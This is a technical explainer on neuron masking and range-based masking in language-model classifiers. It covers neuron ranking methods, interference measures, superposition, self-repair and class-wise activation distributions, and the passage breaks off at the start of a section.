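# Neuron masking, range-based masking and unintended interference between concepts in multi-class models

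## What masking a neuron means and how its side effects are measured

Neuron masking is a technique from interpretability research, the study of what happens inside neural networks. A network turns an input, such as a news article, into an output, such as the label "Sports", by computing a long chain of intermediate numbers. Masking a neuron means overwriting one of those numbers, usually with zero, every time the network runs. If the network then stops recognising sports articles but still sorts everything else correctly, this is evidence that the neuron contributes to recognising sports. A mask that removed one concept without affecting the others would also be a way to edit a model without retraining it.

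Masking neurons to remove one concept usually affects others too, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. For example, a mask aimed at sports can damage the model's answers about business. This damage is called unintended interference. Neurons are polysemantic partly because a network can store more features than it has neurons. Researchers have proposed reducing interference by masking a neuron only while its activation is in a range typical of the target concept (range-based masking), or by intervening on directions and learned features that involve many neurons at once.

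The study of single neurons is older than today's language models. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace the modern work to visualisations of the filters in AlexNet, an image network, and to researchers who inspected recurrent text networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. In 2019 Dalvi and colleagues automated the search by using the weights of a trained classifier to estimate each neuron's importance. Most masking studies still begin with an automatic ranking of neurons.

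### What counts as a neuron

The word covers three different objects, and a result about one need not hold for the others.

Current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and hold a vector of numbers, the hidden state, for every token at every layer. In much of the masking literature, a neuron is one coordinate of that vector. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025), which proposed range-based masking for language models, uses $h^l_j$ for the $j$-th coordinate of the hidden state at layer $l$. BERT, an older and fairly small transformer, has 768 such coordinates per layer.

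Each transformer layer also contains a small feed-forward network, the MLP (multilayer perceptron). It computes a larger set of intermediate values from the hidden state, passes them through a nonlinear function and adds the result back to the hidden state. Other studies use "neuron" only for one of these intermediate values. Zeroing such an MLP unit removes only that unit's contribution, whereas zeroing a hidden-state coordinate removes the sum of everything earlier layers added to it.

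In image networks, a neuron is usually a channel. A convolutional network slides a small filter across the image and computes one activation at each position. The grid of activations from one filter is a channel, and masking the channel blanks the whole grid.

In this setting, a concept is a labelled category of inputs, such as a topic, an emotion or a part of speech. The target concept is the one an intervention aims to remove, and the auxiliary concepts are the other concepts in the same task.

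### A masking study, step by step

Haider and colleagues follow a typical procedure. They use BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 fine-tuned on the classification task, and Llama-3.2-3B prompted with a few solved examples.

1. Run the model on labelled training items and store the hidden state at one layer, here the penultimate one. The stored vector comes from the token at which the model produces its label. Sort the stored vectors by class.
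2. Choose a target class and rank all neurons by how strongly some measure ties them to it. This ordering is the saliency ranking.
3. Mask the top share of the ranking. Haider and colleagues take 50% of neurons in BERT and GPT-2 and 30% in Llama.
4. Run the masked model on items from every class, and compare its accuracy and confidence with those of the unmasked model.
5. Start again with the next class as the target. A task with 14 classes yields 14 experiments, each with one target and 13 auxiliary concepts.

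When the share in the third step is half, "switching off the neurons for sports" means switching off 384 coordinates of BERT's hidden state together, so the outcome is weak evidence about any one of them. A different set of the same size might also have done as much harm. *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models* (Antverg and Belinkov, 2021), which studies grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, controls for this by also testing a random ordering of the neurons and the reverse of each ranking. A ranking that beats neither control has not identified the neurons that matter for the attribute.

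### Three ways to rank neurons

BERT's 768 coordinates can be ranked in 768! ways, too many to search directly for the best one. Finding even the best subset of a given size is NP-hard, so every method in use relies on a heuristic.

Mean absolute activation, often under the name "max activation", takes the average size of a neuron's activation on items of the target class:

$$s_j^c = \frac{1}{|H_c|}\sum_{h \in H_c} |h_j|$$

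where $H_c$ is the set of stored vectors for class $c$. The absolute value is there because strongly negative activations also carry signal.

A linear probe is a classifier trained to predict the class from the stored vectors. It learns one weight per neuron and class, and neurons with large absolute weights rank high. Antverg and Belinkov stress that, because the probe is separate from the model under study, it can find information that a layer encodes but the model never uses to produce its output.

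Their own alternative does without a probe and compares class means. With $q(c)$ for the average vector of class $c$, the score is

$$r = \sum_{c,c'} |q(c) - q(c')|$$

taken coordinate by coordinate. With two classes this reduces to the difference between two means. With more, the sum runs over all pairs, so the formula as written gives one ordering for the whole task and not a separate one for each class.

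These ranking methods can disagree sharply. Suppose one neuron sits at 6.0 on every article, while another averages 3.0 on sports and close to zero elsewhere. Mean absolute activation ranks the constant neuron higher for every topic, including sports. The difference of means gives the constant neuron a score of zero and ranks the sports neuron higher for sports. Ranking by size alone therefore tends to select neurons that are active for all classes, and masking those can easily interfere with other concepts. Haider and colleagues nonetheless use this ranking for their main experiments, arguing that it suppresses the target most strongly and harms the auxiliary concepts about as much as the other rankings do.

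### What to put in the neuron's place

Masking a neuron usually means setting its activation to zero. If that activation normally stays between 6 and 10, the later layers have hardly ever received a zero from the neuron, so any loss of accuracy reflects both the missing information and the unfamiliar input.

Replacing the activation with its mean avoids some of this, because the neuron takes an ordinary value that no longer varies with the input. The result depends on which data the mean is computed on. Haider and colleagues use Wikipedia text rather than the classification data. Scaling the activation down, $\phi(x) = \alpha x$ with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, is a milder option. It keeps the order of a neuron's values across inputs, so later layers may still be able to detect the concept from the weaker signal.

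Besides removing neurons, Antverg and Belinkov shift the activations of chosen neurons from the mean for one label towards the mean for another, such as from present towards past tense, and check whether the predicted word changes accordingly.

### The ideal, and how far the measures capture it

Haider and colleagues state what a perfect erasure would do. Let $M(x)$ be the label that the original model gives to input $x$, and $M'(x)$ the label after the intervention. Erasing class $c$ should give

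$$M'(x) \neq M(x) \ \text{ if } M(x) = c, \qquad M'(x) = M(x) \ \text{ if } M(x) \neq c.$$

Masking $c$ must change the model's answer for every input that the model previously labeled $c$, and for no other input. This condition is based on the model's own answers rather than the true labels, so if $c$ is sports, an article that the model wrongly labeled as sports should also get a different label. The condition doesn't specify what the new label should be.

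*Causal Abstraction* (2023) gives a similar but more general account, in which an ablation succeeds if it degrades one specified behaviour and leaves the others unchanged. It adds that ablation can show whether a model uses a concept, but not how the model uses it.

In practice, researchers report the change in accuracy on the target class and the change in mean accuracy over the auxiliary classes. They do the same for confidence, the probability that the model assigns to the correct class. Measuring confidence reveals damage that accuracy misses. If a mask lowers the probability of the correct label from 0.95 to 0.55, the prediction and the accuracy stay the same, but the model is closer to making an error.

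Accuracy also differs from the ideal condition because it counts correct answers, not unchanged ones. Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 business articles correctly. If a mask turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays at 80% although 20 answers have changed. For Llama, Haider and colleagues largely avoid this problem by keeping only items that the model labelled correctly before the intervention. Two of their three multi-class datasets therefore start at an accuracy of 1.000, and any drop equals the share of answers that changed. The third starts at 0.815, which is inconsistent with keeping only correctly labelled items. This selection also removes the hard items, whose labels are probably the easiest to change.

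*Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2025) combines the two accuracy figures into one score by subtracting the average drop on the auxiliary concepts from the drop on the target. It calls a mask with a higher score more precise. A single score is convenient for ranking methods, but it hides the size of each drop. A mask that lowers accuracy by 90 points on the target and 40 on the others scores the same as one that lowers it by 50 on the target and leaves the others unchanged. The notation is also easy to confuse. In Haider and colleagues' tables, $\Delta\mathrm{Acc}$ is the change on the target alone, with a minus sign for a loss, while for Fereidouni and colleagues $\Delta_{\mathrm{Acc}}$ is the difference between the two drops.

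The auxiliary classes of one task cover only a small part of what a language model can do, so perplexity and MMLU are used to measure broader side effects. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts ordinary text. It is the exponential of the average negative log-probability that the model gives to each actual next token, so lower is better. Before masking, Llama-3.2-3B has a perplexity of 7.007 on Wikipedia text, roughly the uncertainty of choosing among seven equally likely tokens. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge and reasoning with four options per question. The same model scores 0.53 before masking, while guessing would give 0.25. MMLU is the coarser measure here. The class-by-class changes that Haider and colleagues report come in steps of 0.005, which is what a sample of 200 questions would produce, so a change of 0.01 may be a difference of two questions.

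### Why the number of classes matters

Three text datasets recur in this literature. AG-News consists of news articles on four topics, which *Learning Graph Pooling and Hybrid Convolutional Operations for Text Representations* (2019) lists as World, Sports, Business and Sci/Tech. Each topic has 30,000 training and 1,900 test items, according to *Neural Graph Machines* (2017). Emotions consists of short sentences labelled with one of six feelings; for example, "i feel romantic too" is labelled love. DBPedia-14 consists of the titles and abstracts of Wikipedia articles. According to *Text Understanding from Scratch* (2015), it has 14 non-overlapping classes, with 40,000 training and 5,000 test items drawn at random from each. *Text classification with pixel embedding* (2019) lists the classes, which include Company, Artist, Athlete, Village, Plant, Album and Film.

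Much other work uses two-class tasks, such as deciding whether a film review is positive or negative, and there the auxiliary score can mislead. If a model may answer only "positive" or "negative", any input it stops assigning to one class must be assigned to the other. A mask that simply biases the model towards "negative" therefore wipes out accuracy on positive reviews and raises it on negative ones. Haider and colleagues' results for GPT-2 on IMDB film reviews fit this pattern, with target accuracy down by 0.935 and auxiliary accuracy up by 0.050. Those two changes could come from either a precise erasure or a model that now answers "negative" to nearly everything. In Llama, however, both classes lose accuracy on the same task, possibly because a prompted language model can also produce a word that is neither label.

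With more classes, a broken model can't score well on the auxiliary classes by always predicting the same one. Such a model scores 100% on them in a two-class task, but 33% with four classes and about 8% with 14. To keep a good auxiliary score on DBPedia-14, a masked model must still tell 13 kinds of article apart.

With more classes, the damage from masking can be very uneven, because some topics overlap more than others. An article about a chip maker's earnings could pass for Business or Sci/Tech, so a mask aimed at one of these may well hurt the other and spare Sports. An average hides this unevenness, which matters to someone who wants to remove a concept from a working system. On DBPedia-14, a mean auxiliary loss of 0.077 could mean that all 13 other classes lost about eight points each, or that one was lost entirely and the other 12 were unaffected.

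Interference also depends on which class is targeted. When Haider and colleagues mask whole neurons in GPT-2 on this dataset, the mean auxiliary loss ranges from 0.003 to 0.393 across target classes. Their summary table reports a 10% trimmed mean of the 14 experiments, which normally drops the highest and lowest values before averaging, so the summary figure excludes the target with the worst interference. Their class-by-class tables include that target, but even there each auxiliary entry is an average over 13 classes.

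## Why masking one neuron can change several answers

A classifier can use the same activation in the score of every class, so overwriting that activation can change answers unrelated to the target. The arithmetic of the classifier's last step shows which answers change. It is harder to explain why trained networks share neurons, and the theory is less settled.

### From one activation to several scores

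Many classifiers end in a linear readout, which scores each class $k$ by a weighted sum of the activations:

$$z_k = \sum_j w_{kj} h_j$$

Here $h_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, and $w_{kj}$ is the weight that connects it to class $k$. The model's answer is the class with the highest score.

Setting $h_j$ to zero removes one term from each class's sum, so the score of class $k$ changes by $-w_{kj}h_j$. The neuron has a separate weight for every class, so the mask changes every score where that weight isn't zero.

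A lower score doesn't change the answer by itself, because the rival scores may fall too. Suppose class $k$ is ahead of class $r$. The mask puts $r$ ahead when

$$(w_{kj} - w_{rj})\,h_j > z_k - z_r.$$

The left side is how much more the score for $k$ drops than the score for $r$, and the right side is the margin by which $k$ exceeded $r$ before masking. If the neuron has no weight for $r$, the answer changes as soon as the drop in $k$'s score exceeds that margin.

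For example, a model with two neurons, $h_1$ and $h_2$, could score three classes as $z_A = 2h_1$, $z_B = 1.5h_1 + h_2$ and $z_C = 1.5h_2$. The table shows what happens when $h_1$ is masked on a typical input from each class.

| Input | $(h_1, h_2)$ | Scores A, B, C before | Answer | Scores A, B, C after | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0.5) | 6, 5, 0.75 | A | 0, 0.5, 0.75 | C |
| B | (1, 2) | 2, 3.5, 3 | B | 0, 2, 3 | C |
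| C | (0, 2) | 0, 2, 3 | C | 0, 2, 3 | C |

The mask erases A, as intended, but it also changes the model's answer on the B input from B to C. On that input, B's score falls by 1.5 points and C's stays the same, while B's margin was only 0.5. The answer on the C input doesn't change because $h_1$ was already zero there. Ranking neurons by activation size would not have revealed the risk to B, because $h_1$ ranks first for A but second for B.

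When masking changes the top answer, the runner-up doesn't always replace it. On the A input, B came second, but C wins after masking because B also loses 4.5 points. The masked B and C inputs have identical activations, (0, 2), so no later computation that receives only these two neurons can distinguish them.

Milder interventions can do worse. Halving $h_1$ leaves A correct, with scores of 3, 2.75 and 0.75, but B already becomes C, with 1, 2.75 and 3. As $h_1$ shrinks, B flips at two thirds of its original value and A only at one third, so the auxiliary class breaks before the target does. Replacing $h_1$ with its mean over the three inputs, 1.33, keeps both A and B correct and turns C into B. The damage thus falls on the one class that zeroing spared. (Since $h_1$ is near 3 on A inputs and near 1 on B inputs, range-based masking could in principle treat them differently.)

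When a mask covers several neurons, the score shifts from masking each one add up. Masking them together can therefore change an answer even if masking any one of them would not, and large shifts in opposite directions can cancel. The formula is exact only for neurons that feed the readout directly. If the masked neurons are in an earlier layer, later layers transform the change before it reaches the scores, and the effective weights vary with the input.

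### Why concepts share neurons

One reason is that two classes can depend on the same information, which can happen even if the neuron isn't polysemantic. Suppose a neuron responds only to company names. Company names are evidence for both Business and Sci/Tech, so a good readout gives the neuron weight for both, and masking it hurts both. If the neuron is equally active on articles from the two classes, even a more selective way of masking it can't hurt one class without hurting the other.

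Polysemantic neurons are a separate problem. Barez and colleagues call a neuron polysemantic if two distinct concepts each make it strongly active and intervening on those activations affects behaviour associated with both. Haider and colleagues use a looser test that needs no causal evidence. They count a neuron as polysemantic if it ranks as salient for more than one class.

The best-known explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, which Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, demonstrated in small artificial networks. They treat a feature, such as "mentions a dog", as a direction in the space of activations. The hidden vector is the sum of the directions of all active features, each scaled by the feature's strength. A space with $m$ dimensions has room for only $m$ directions at right angles. With more features than that, some directions must overlap,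 and reading out one feature picks up part of the others. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the theory, write the readout of feature $i$ along a direction $v_i$ as

$$v_i \cdot h = (v_i \cdot w_i)\,f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (v_i \cdot w_j)\,f_j,$$

where $f_j$ is the strength of feature $j$ and $w_j$ its direction. The sum on the right is the unwanted part. It costs little if the features are sparse, meaning that each is zero on most inputs, because the other features then seldom contribute.

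Elhage and colleagues trained a network to compress $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and then reconstruct them. The reconstruction passed through a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. With five features, two dimensions and no sparsity, the network stored the two most important features at right angles and dropped the rest. When each feature was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. A version without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions.

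The easiest arrangement to analyse is the opposite pair, in which one neuron stores two features as $h = f_1 - f_2$. A positive activation indicates the first feature and a negative one the second, so the code fails only when both are active. Shi and colleagues calculate that if each feature is independently 1 with probability $p$ and otherwise 0, the expected squared error is $2p^2$, compared with $p$ for a network that stores one feature and treats the other as always absent. At $p = 0.05$, sharing the neuron reduces the error from 0.05 to 0.005, but masking it deletes both features.

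In other arrangements the damage is partial. If three features lie in a plane at 120° to one another, with the first along the axis of neuron 1, masking neuron 1 deletes the first feature and leaves the other two readable at three quarters of their strength. Elhage and colleagues also trained networks with ten features and five hidden neurons, and found that very sparse features each used a pair of neurons. Five neurons form ten pairs, so if every feature has its own pair, each neuron helps represent four features. Masking one neuron would weaken those four and leave the other six unchanged.

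If features outnumber neurons, they can't each have a neuron of their own, and *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) derives polysemantic neurons from this pigeonhole argument. The argument doesn't determine which features end up together. Scherlis and colleagues (2022), whose results Shi and colleagues review, treat dimensions as a limited budget and define a feature's capacity as its share:

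$$C_i = \frac{\|w_i\|^4}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

A feature at right angles to all others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has a capacity of ½, and each of five features arranged in a pentagon has ⅖. The capacities can't add up to more than $m$, the number of dimensions. In the model, the most important features get a full dimension each, the least important get nothing, and those in between can share dimensions. Sharing helps only if the features' kurtosis, a measure of how much rare large values dominate, exceeds 3. A feature that takes the values $+1$ and $-1$ equally often on a share $p$ of inputs, and is zero otherwise, has a kurtosis of $1/p$, which exceeds 3 when the feature is active on fewer than a third of inputs.

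That model assumes independent features, but the classes of one task exclude each other. Elhage and colleagues found that features that never occur together tend to share a dimension, ideally in opposite directions, while features that occur together tend to be at right angles. If language models follow the same pattern, the classes of one task are especially likely to share dimensions. However, Elhage and colleagues warn that it is very unclear how far their results generalise to real networks.

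In classification tasks, a shortage of dimensions can't fully explain why classes share neurons. BERT has 768 dimensions, enough to give each of the 14 classes in DBPedia-14 more than 50 of its own. Either the many other features that BERT stores create the shortage, or the sharing has another cause.

Shi and colleagues report that Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found a way for features to end up sharing a neuron even in networks with at least as many neurons as features. Training starts from random weights, so several features can by chance start out closest to the same neuron. Noise, or a penalty that favours sparse activations, can then keep them there. Lecomte and colleagues proved this for simplified networks and also observed it in trained ones. A wider model would therefore still have some shared neurons, even though it has room to give each feature its own.

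For these reasons, a polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. Barez and colleagues regard superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and note that methods for extracting learned features can find interpretable features even without superposition.

### Do the axes mean anything?

Whether a neuron appears shared can depend on the choice of axes. Suppose a network stores two features at right angles, each on its own neuron. If both directions rotate by 45°, they stay at right angles and a readout that rotates with them still recovers both features perfectly, but each neuron now responds to both. The first feature produces the activations (0.71, 0.71) and the second (−0.71, 0.71). Masking the first neuron leaves (0, 0.71) in either case, so the network can no longer distinguish the two features, even though they didn't interfere with each other before masking.

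In principle, a transformer's hidden state can be rotated, giving every coordinate a different value, without changing the model's outputs. This requires multiplying all the weights that write into the hidden state by a rotation and all the weights that read from it by the inverse. Layer normalisation, which rescales the hidden state between layers, complicates this, but Barez and colleagues explain that most of it can be folded into the neighbouring weights. Elhage and colleagues therefore say that the hidden state has no privileged basis, in the sense that its coordinates are no more meaningful than any other set of perpendicular directions.

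The intermediate values of an MLP have a privileged basis because a nonlinear function acts on each of them separately. ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), but rotating the axes by 45°, applying ReLU and rotating back gives (1, −1). The result depends on the choice of axes. This makes features more likely to align with the MLP's own axes during training, but doesn't guarantee it. Elhage and colleagues usually reserve the word "neuron" for coordinates in a privileged basis.

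Haider and colleagues mask coordinates of the hidden state. Training may still favour particular coordinates, but the architecture gives no strong reason to expect this. Such a mask could look selective even if the coordinates were meaningless. Suppose every concept has a randomly oriented direction in BERT's 768 dimensions, and a perfect ranking identifies the 384 coordinates where the target's direction is largest in magnitude. On average, those coordinates would hold about 93% of the target direction's squared length and about 50% of any unrelated direction's. Masking them would remove nearly all of the target's signal and about half of any unrelated concept's. A larger loss on the target than on the auxiliary concepts therefore doesn't show that the masked coordinates are natural units of the model.

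### When networks compute with shared neurons

Features can share neurons during computation, as well as when they are stored for a later readout. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with 40 hidden neurons to compute the absolute values of 100 features. When the features were sparse enough, the network computed useful approximations even though each neuron handled several features.

Some of the network's neurons had different weights for two features. In a simplified version, the first feature enters a neuron with weight 2 and leaves with weight ½, while the second enters with weight −½ and leaves with weight 2. The activation is 2 when the first feature is +1 and ½ when the second is −1, but the neuron contributes 1 to the correct output in both cases. Mean absolute activation would therefore score the neuron four times higher for the first feature, even though masking it removes equal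 amounts from both. The network also needed a second neuron to suppress false signals, because an activation of 2 caused by the first feature adds 4 to the output for the second. Masking that suppressing neuron could create a wrong answer without removing any evidence for the right one.

More recent theoretical work examines how much a network can compute this way. According to the summary in *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026), Hänni and colleagues (2024) constructed networks of width $m$ that imitate sparse logical circuits of width roughly $m^{3/2}$. Their design alternates layers that compute with layers that correct errors. Adler and Shavit (2024) came close to $m^2$ by applying a threshold after every stage. Shi and colleagues report that Adler and Shavit also proved that, for certain families of logical functions, a network can compute at most on the order of $m^2/\log m$ of them.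 Storing the results takes far fewer dimensions, because the number needed grows only as the logarithm of the number of features.

Masking a neuron can therefore cause errors before the final readout. A shared neuron in an earlier layer can feed several intermediate calculations, and errors in those can spread to every answer that uses them. If trained networks contain thresholds or error-correcting layers like those in the proofs, these could remove small disturbances but let slightly larger ones through. The relation between mask size and damage would then be far from linear.

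These proofs show what a network could do, but training may not produce it. *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026) compares networks that have fewer neurons than the 100 features they must process. The network trained to minimise squared error learned half the features perfectly and ignored the rest. Minimising the fourth power of the error, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, produced a network that learned all 100 about equally well by sharing neurons. The best baseline without sharing had about 26 times the loss of this network. How much a model shares its neurons may depend on the training objective as well as the number of features, so researchers have to measure it in each model.

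Superposition also affects the weights, including those from features to output scores. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025), in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights*, point out that when two sets of features overlap, some of the effective connections between them exist only because of the overlap. These connections don't improve the model's predictions, but masking a neuron can still change the output through them. When Olah and colleagues trained two small networks from different random starts, the useful weights agreed but the interference weights were unrelated. Some of the collateral damage in a masking study might therefore change if someone retrained the model from a different random start. In a more realistic version of their network, useful and interference weights overlapped in size, so discarding small weights wouldn't separate them. Olah and colleagues describe the work as preliminary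 and ask readers to place low confidence in it.

### Why a harmless mask proves little

If masking a neuron lowers accuracy on several classes, the model was using that neuron for several classes, or at least depended on its usual value. However, a model can also use a neuron for several concepts and lose no accuracy when the neuron is masked.

Redundant coding alone can hide neurons' importance when they are masked one at a time. Suppose a class's score is $h_1 + h_2$, both neurons have an activation of 2 on its inputs, and the strongest rival scores 1.5. Masking either neuron leaves a score of 2, so the answer stays correct. Masking both reduces the score to 0, and the answer becomes wrong. Someone testing single neurons would conclude that neither matters, although the class depends entirely on the two of them. Masking large sets of neurons avoids this mistake.

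Later layers can also make up for what the mask removes, an effect known as self-repair. In transformers, attention layers move information between tokens. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found that ablating one attention layer caused another to compensate. This happened even in models trained without dropout, which randomly switches off units during training and might be expected to encourage backups.

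Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, ablated individual attention heads, the parallel units inside an attention layer, in models of several families and sizes. The rest of the model compensated incompletely for the lost head, by amounts that varied greatly between prompts, and sometimes it overcompensated. They found that two mechanisms contributed. Removing a head changes the scaling factor in the final layer normalisation, and a sparse set of neurons that normally oppose the head's effect do so less when its signal is gone.

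Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that such opposition explains self-repair in general, and that nothing needs to switch on after the ablation. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false, using pairs of statements that differed only in the fact asserted. In each model, one or two MLP neurons accounted for 53% to 57% of the margin between the right and the wrong verdict. Ahmad and colleagues then changed the signal in these core neurons step by step, and measured how much later neurons and directions contributed to the verdict. Their model of the contribution of a later unit $r$ is a straight line,

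$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is 1 for the unmodified signal, 0 for the midpoint between the true and the false statement, and −1 for the opposite statement's signal. If $\gamma_r$ is negative, the unit is a counterweight, and its opposition weakens as the core signal weakens. The slope was reliably different from zero for 68 of the 81 units that the core could influence, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three values of $\lambda$ also predicted the values in between fairly well, which a backup that switches on at some threshold would not produce.

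All four models performed the same true-or-false task, and Ahmad and colleagues chose units whose output weights favour or suppress words for truth and falsehood, so counterweights may be less common elsewhere. However, they found the same pattern in seven attention heads of GPT-2 Small on a different task. If the account is right, masking a counterweight alone should raise the model's confidence in the correct answer, so an improvement in an auxiliary class under a mask isn't necessarily a measurement error.

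Their scale also shows a problem with zeroing. Suppose a neuron averages 6 on one class and 10 on another. The midpoint is 8, so each class average lies 2 away from it. Zero lies 8 away, on the side of the class with the lower activations. Setting the neuron to zero therefore gives later layers a signal for that class four times as strong as usual, rather than removing the information about the class. This could leave that class unharmed while harming the other. Ahmad and colleagues found that the straight line no longer holds far outside the natural range, so it can't predict the effect of so large a change.

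Self-repair can hide more of the damage when the mask is in an early layer, because most of the network can still compensate. Haider and colleagues mask the penultimate layer, which leaves only one layer and the readout after the mask, so self-repair probably hides less of the damage in their results. Redundancy within the masked layer can still hide some of it, particularly when the mask covers only a few neurons.

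## What recorded activations show about shared neurons and separate ranges

Recording a network's activations doesn't change the model, so self-repair and unfamiliar inputs can't distort the result. The recordings can show that several concepts activate the same neuron, and whether each concept's activations fall in a separate range, as range-based masking requires, but they can't show that the model uses the difference between ranges.

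### Shared top neurons

Haider and colleagues ranked GPT-2's neurons separately for each class in five datasets and compared the top 30% of each ranking. On IMDB film reviews, the selections for positive and negative reviews shared more than 60% of their neurons, roughly twice the 30% that two random selections of that size would share.

However, the ranking is by mean absolute activation, so some of the shared neurons may have large activations on every input. Haider and colleagues plot two GPT-2 neurons that are in the top 5% for all four AG-News topics. The topics have partly separate distributions on neuron 480, but they overlap completely on neuron 675, so its activation is almost useless for identifying the topic. Both neurons count as polysemantic under their loose definition. Masking neuron 675 might still reduce accuracy on all four topics, since later layers may rely on its usual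 value, but that wouldn't show that the neuron stores four concepts.

Ranking by the difference between class means would exclude neurons like 675, but it wouldn't measure sharing any better on IMDB. With only two classes, the size of the difference is the same for both, so positive and negative reviews would have identical rankings and 100% overlap. Any neuron that separates two classes is informative about both. The overlap of top neurons is therefore a poor measure of how concepts share a neuron, and the distribution of the neuron's values for each class is more useful.

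### The shape of one class's activations

Haider and colleagues collected each neuron's values on all items in one class and used three statistics to compare them with a normal distribution.

Skewness measures the asymmetry of a distribution. It is the average of $((x-\mu)/\sigma)^3$, where $\mu$ is the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation, and it is zero for a symmetrical distribution. In Llama-3.2-3B, the average skewness over all neurons was between −0.003 and 0.007 on the five datasets. Positive and negative values cancel in this average, so it could also be near zero if half the neurons were skewed left and half were skewed right.

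Kurtosis is the average of $((x-\mu)/\sigma)^4$ and equals 3 for a normal distribution. Llama's average kurtosis ranged from 3.2 on Emotions to 4.0 on DBPedia-14, and GPT-2's ranged from 3.0 to 3.9 on the same two datasets. Values above 3 mean extreme activations are somewhat more common than in a normal distribution.

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic is the largest gap, across all activation values, between the share of items at or below a value and the share that a normal distribution would have there. Haider and colleagues call a neuron practically normal if the gap is no more than 0.1, or ten percentage points. In Llama, 91% of neurons met this criterion on DBPedia-14 and more than 99% did on the other four datasets.

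A limit of 0.1 is loose enough that a completely flat distribution would pass, with a gap of about 0.06. An even mixture of two humps with centres three standard deviations apart would also pass, even though a class with that distribution would occupy two ranges. Haider and colleagues argue that their statistics would have revealed activations that fall into disconnected islands. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov criterion would miss moderately separated islands, but the two-hump mixture would have a kurtosis of about 2, so average kurtosis values above 3 do suggest that this pattern isn't typical.

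Even perfectly normally distributed activations would be weak evidence that neurons code concepts in ranges. A hidden-state coordinate is the sum of the outputs of many earlier components, and sums of many small, largely independent terms tend towards a normal distribution. The value along most directions in a high-dimensional space is also a weighted sum of many coordinates, so a random direction that corresponds to no concept would probably look near-normal too. So would a neuron's activations on a random set of articles mislabelled "Sports", provided that the topics overlap enough. The published statistics compare each neuron only with an ideal bell curve. A useful control would compute the same statistics for random directions and shuffled labels.

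In GPT-2's early layers, a neuron's activations can be close to normally distributed for each topic even though the topics' distributions overlap. Haider and colleagues recorded activations from all 12 layers on AG-News and found that 79% of neurons were practically normal in layer 1, 95% in layer 2 and 99% in layer 12. In their plots of six neurons per layer, the distributions for the four topics lie on top of one another in the early layers. They begin to separate around layers 5 and 6 and move further apart after that.

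### How far apart the classes are

A range can isolate a concept only if the concept's activations differ from those of other concepts. A convenient measure of this difference is the separation $d$, the distance between two classes' mean activations on a neuron, in standard deviations. If the mean is 6 for sports and 10 for business, and both classes have a standard deviation of 2, then $d = 2$.

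Haider and colleagues describe the overlap between concepts as minimal in their abstract and as limited elsewhere. Their own pairwise figures are more mixed. They computed the overlap between every pair of classes in a dataset and sorted the results into four bands:

| Model | Dataset | Under 25% | 25–50% | 50–75% | Over 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | DBPedia-14 | 85.9% | 6.2% | 4.2% | 3.8% |
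| BERT | Emotions | 56.1% | 17.9% | 14.2% | 11.8% |
| BERT | AG-News | 52.3% | 20.0% | 14.8% | 12.9% |
| GPT-2 | DBPedia-14 | 66.7% | 13.5% | 10.4% | 9.4% |
| GPT-2 | Emotions | 22.0% | 25.7% | 26.5% | 25.9% |
| GPT-2 | AG-News | 22.9% | 27.0% | 25.7% | 24.4% |
| Llama | DBPedia-14 | 26.8% | 25.4% | 24.2% | 23.7% |
| Llama | Emotions | 4.4% | 19.7% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
| Llama | AG-News | 17.9% | 26.5% | 27.5% | 28.1% |

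"Minimal" fairly describes the overlap in BERT on DBPedia-14, where 85.9% of pairs overlap by less than a quarter. In Llama on Emotions, only 4.4% of pairs overlap that little, and 41.7% overlap by more than three quarters. GPT-2 on Emotions and AG-News is in between, with its pairs spread almost evenly over the four bands.

The overlaps are based on the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). For two classes, this is the probability that a random item from the class with the higher activations scores above a random item from the other. It is 0.5 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap at all. A natural conversion is

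$$\text{overlap} = 2\,(1 - \text{AUROC}),$$

which gives 100% for identical distributions and 0% for separate ones. If this is the conversion behind the table, and both classes have normal distributions with equal spread, an overlap under 25% requires $d$ to exceed about 1.6. An overlap above 75% means that $d$ is below about 0.45.

Even the lowest band can then include substantial confusion, because at $d = 1.6$ the best single cut-off between two classes still puts about a fifth of each class on the wrong side.

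On tasks with many classes, pairwise figures also overstate how well a mask can isolate one class. A DBPedia-14 class needs to be separate from 13 others on the same neuron. If the pairs were independent, which they aren't, an 85.9% chance of low overlap with each other class would mean low overlap with all 13 on only about 14% of neurons.

Haider and colleagues make their strongest claims about salient neurons, but the table seems to cover every neuron, since GPT-2's percentages on AG-News correspond to whole-number counts out of 4,608 (768 neurons times six pairs of topics). In their plots for Llama on AG-News, overlap is lowest in two highly ranked neurons, higher in two from the middle of the ranking, and highest in two from the bottom. Six neurons are too few to show how general this pattern is. The masks in their main experiments also cover 30% or 50% of all neurons, well beyond the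 few at the top. Haider and colleagues acknowledge in their limitations that the distributions partly overlap and that ranges can't fully disentangle the concepts.

### Why some models separate the classes better

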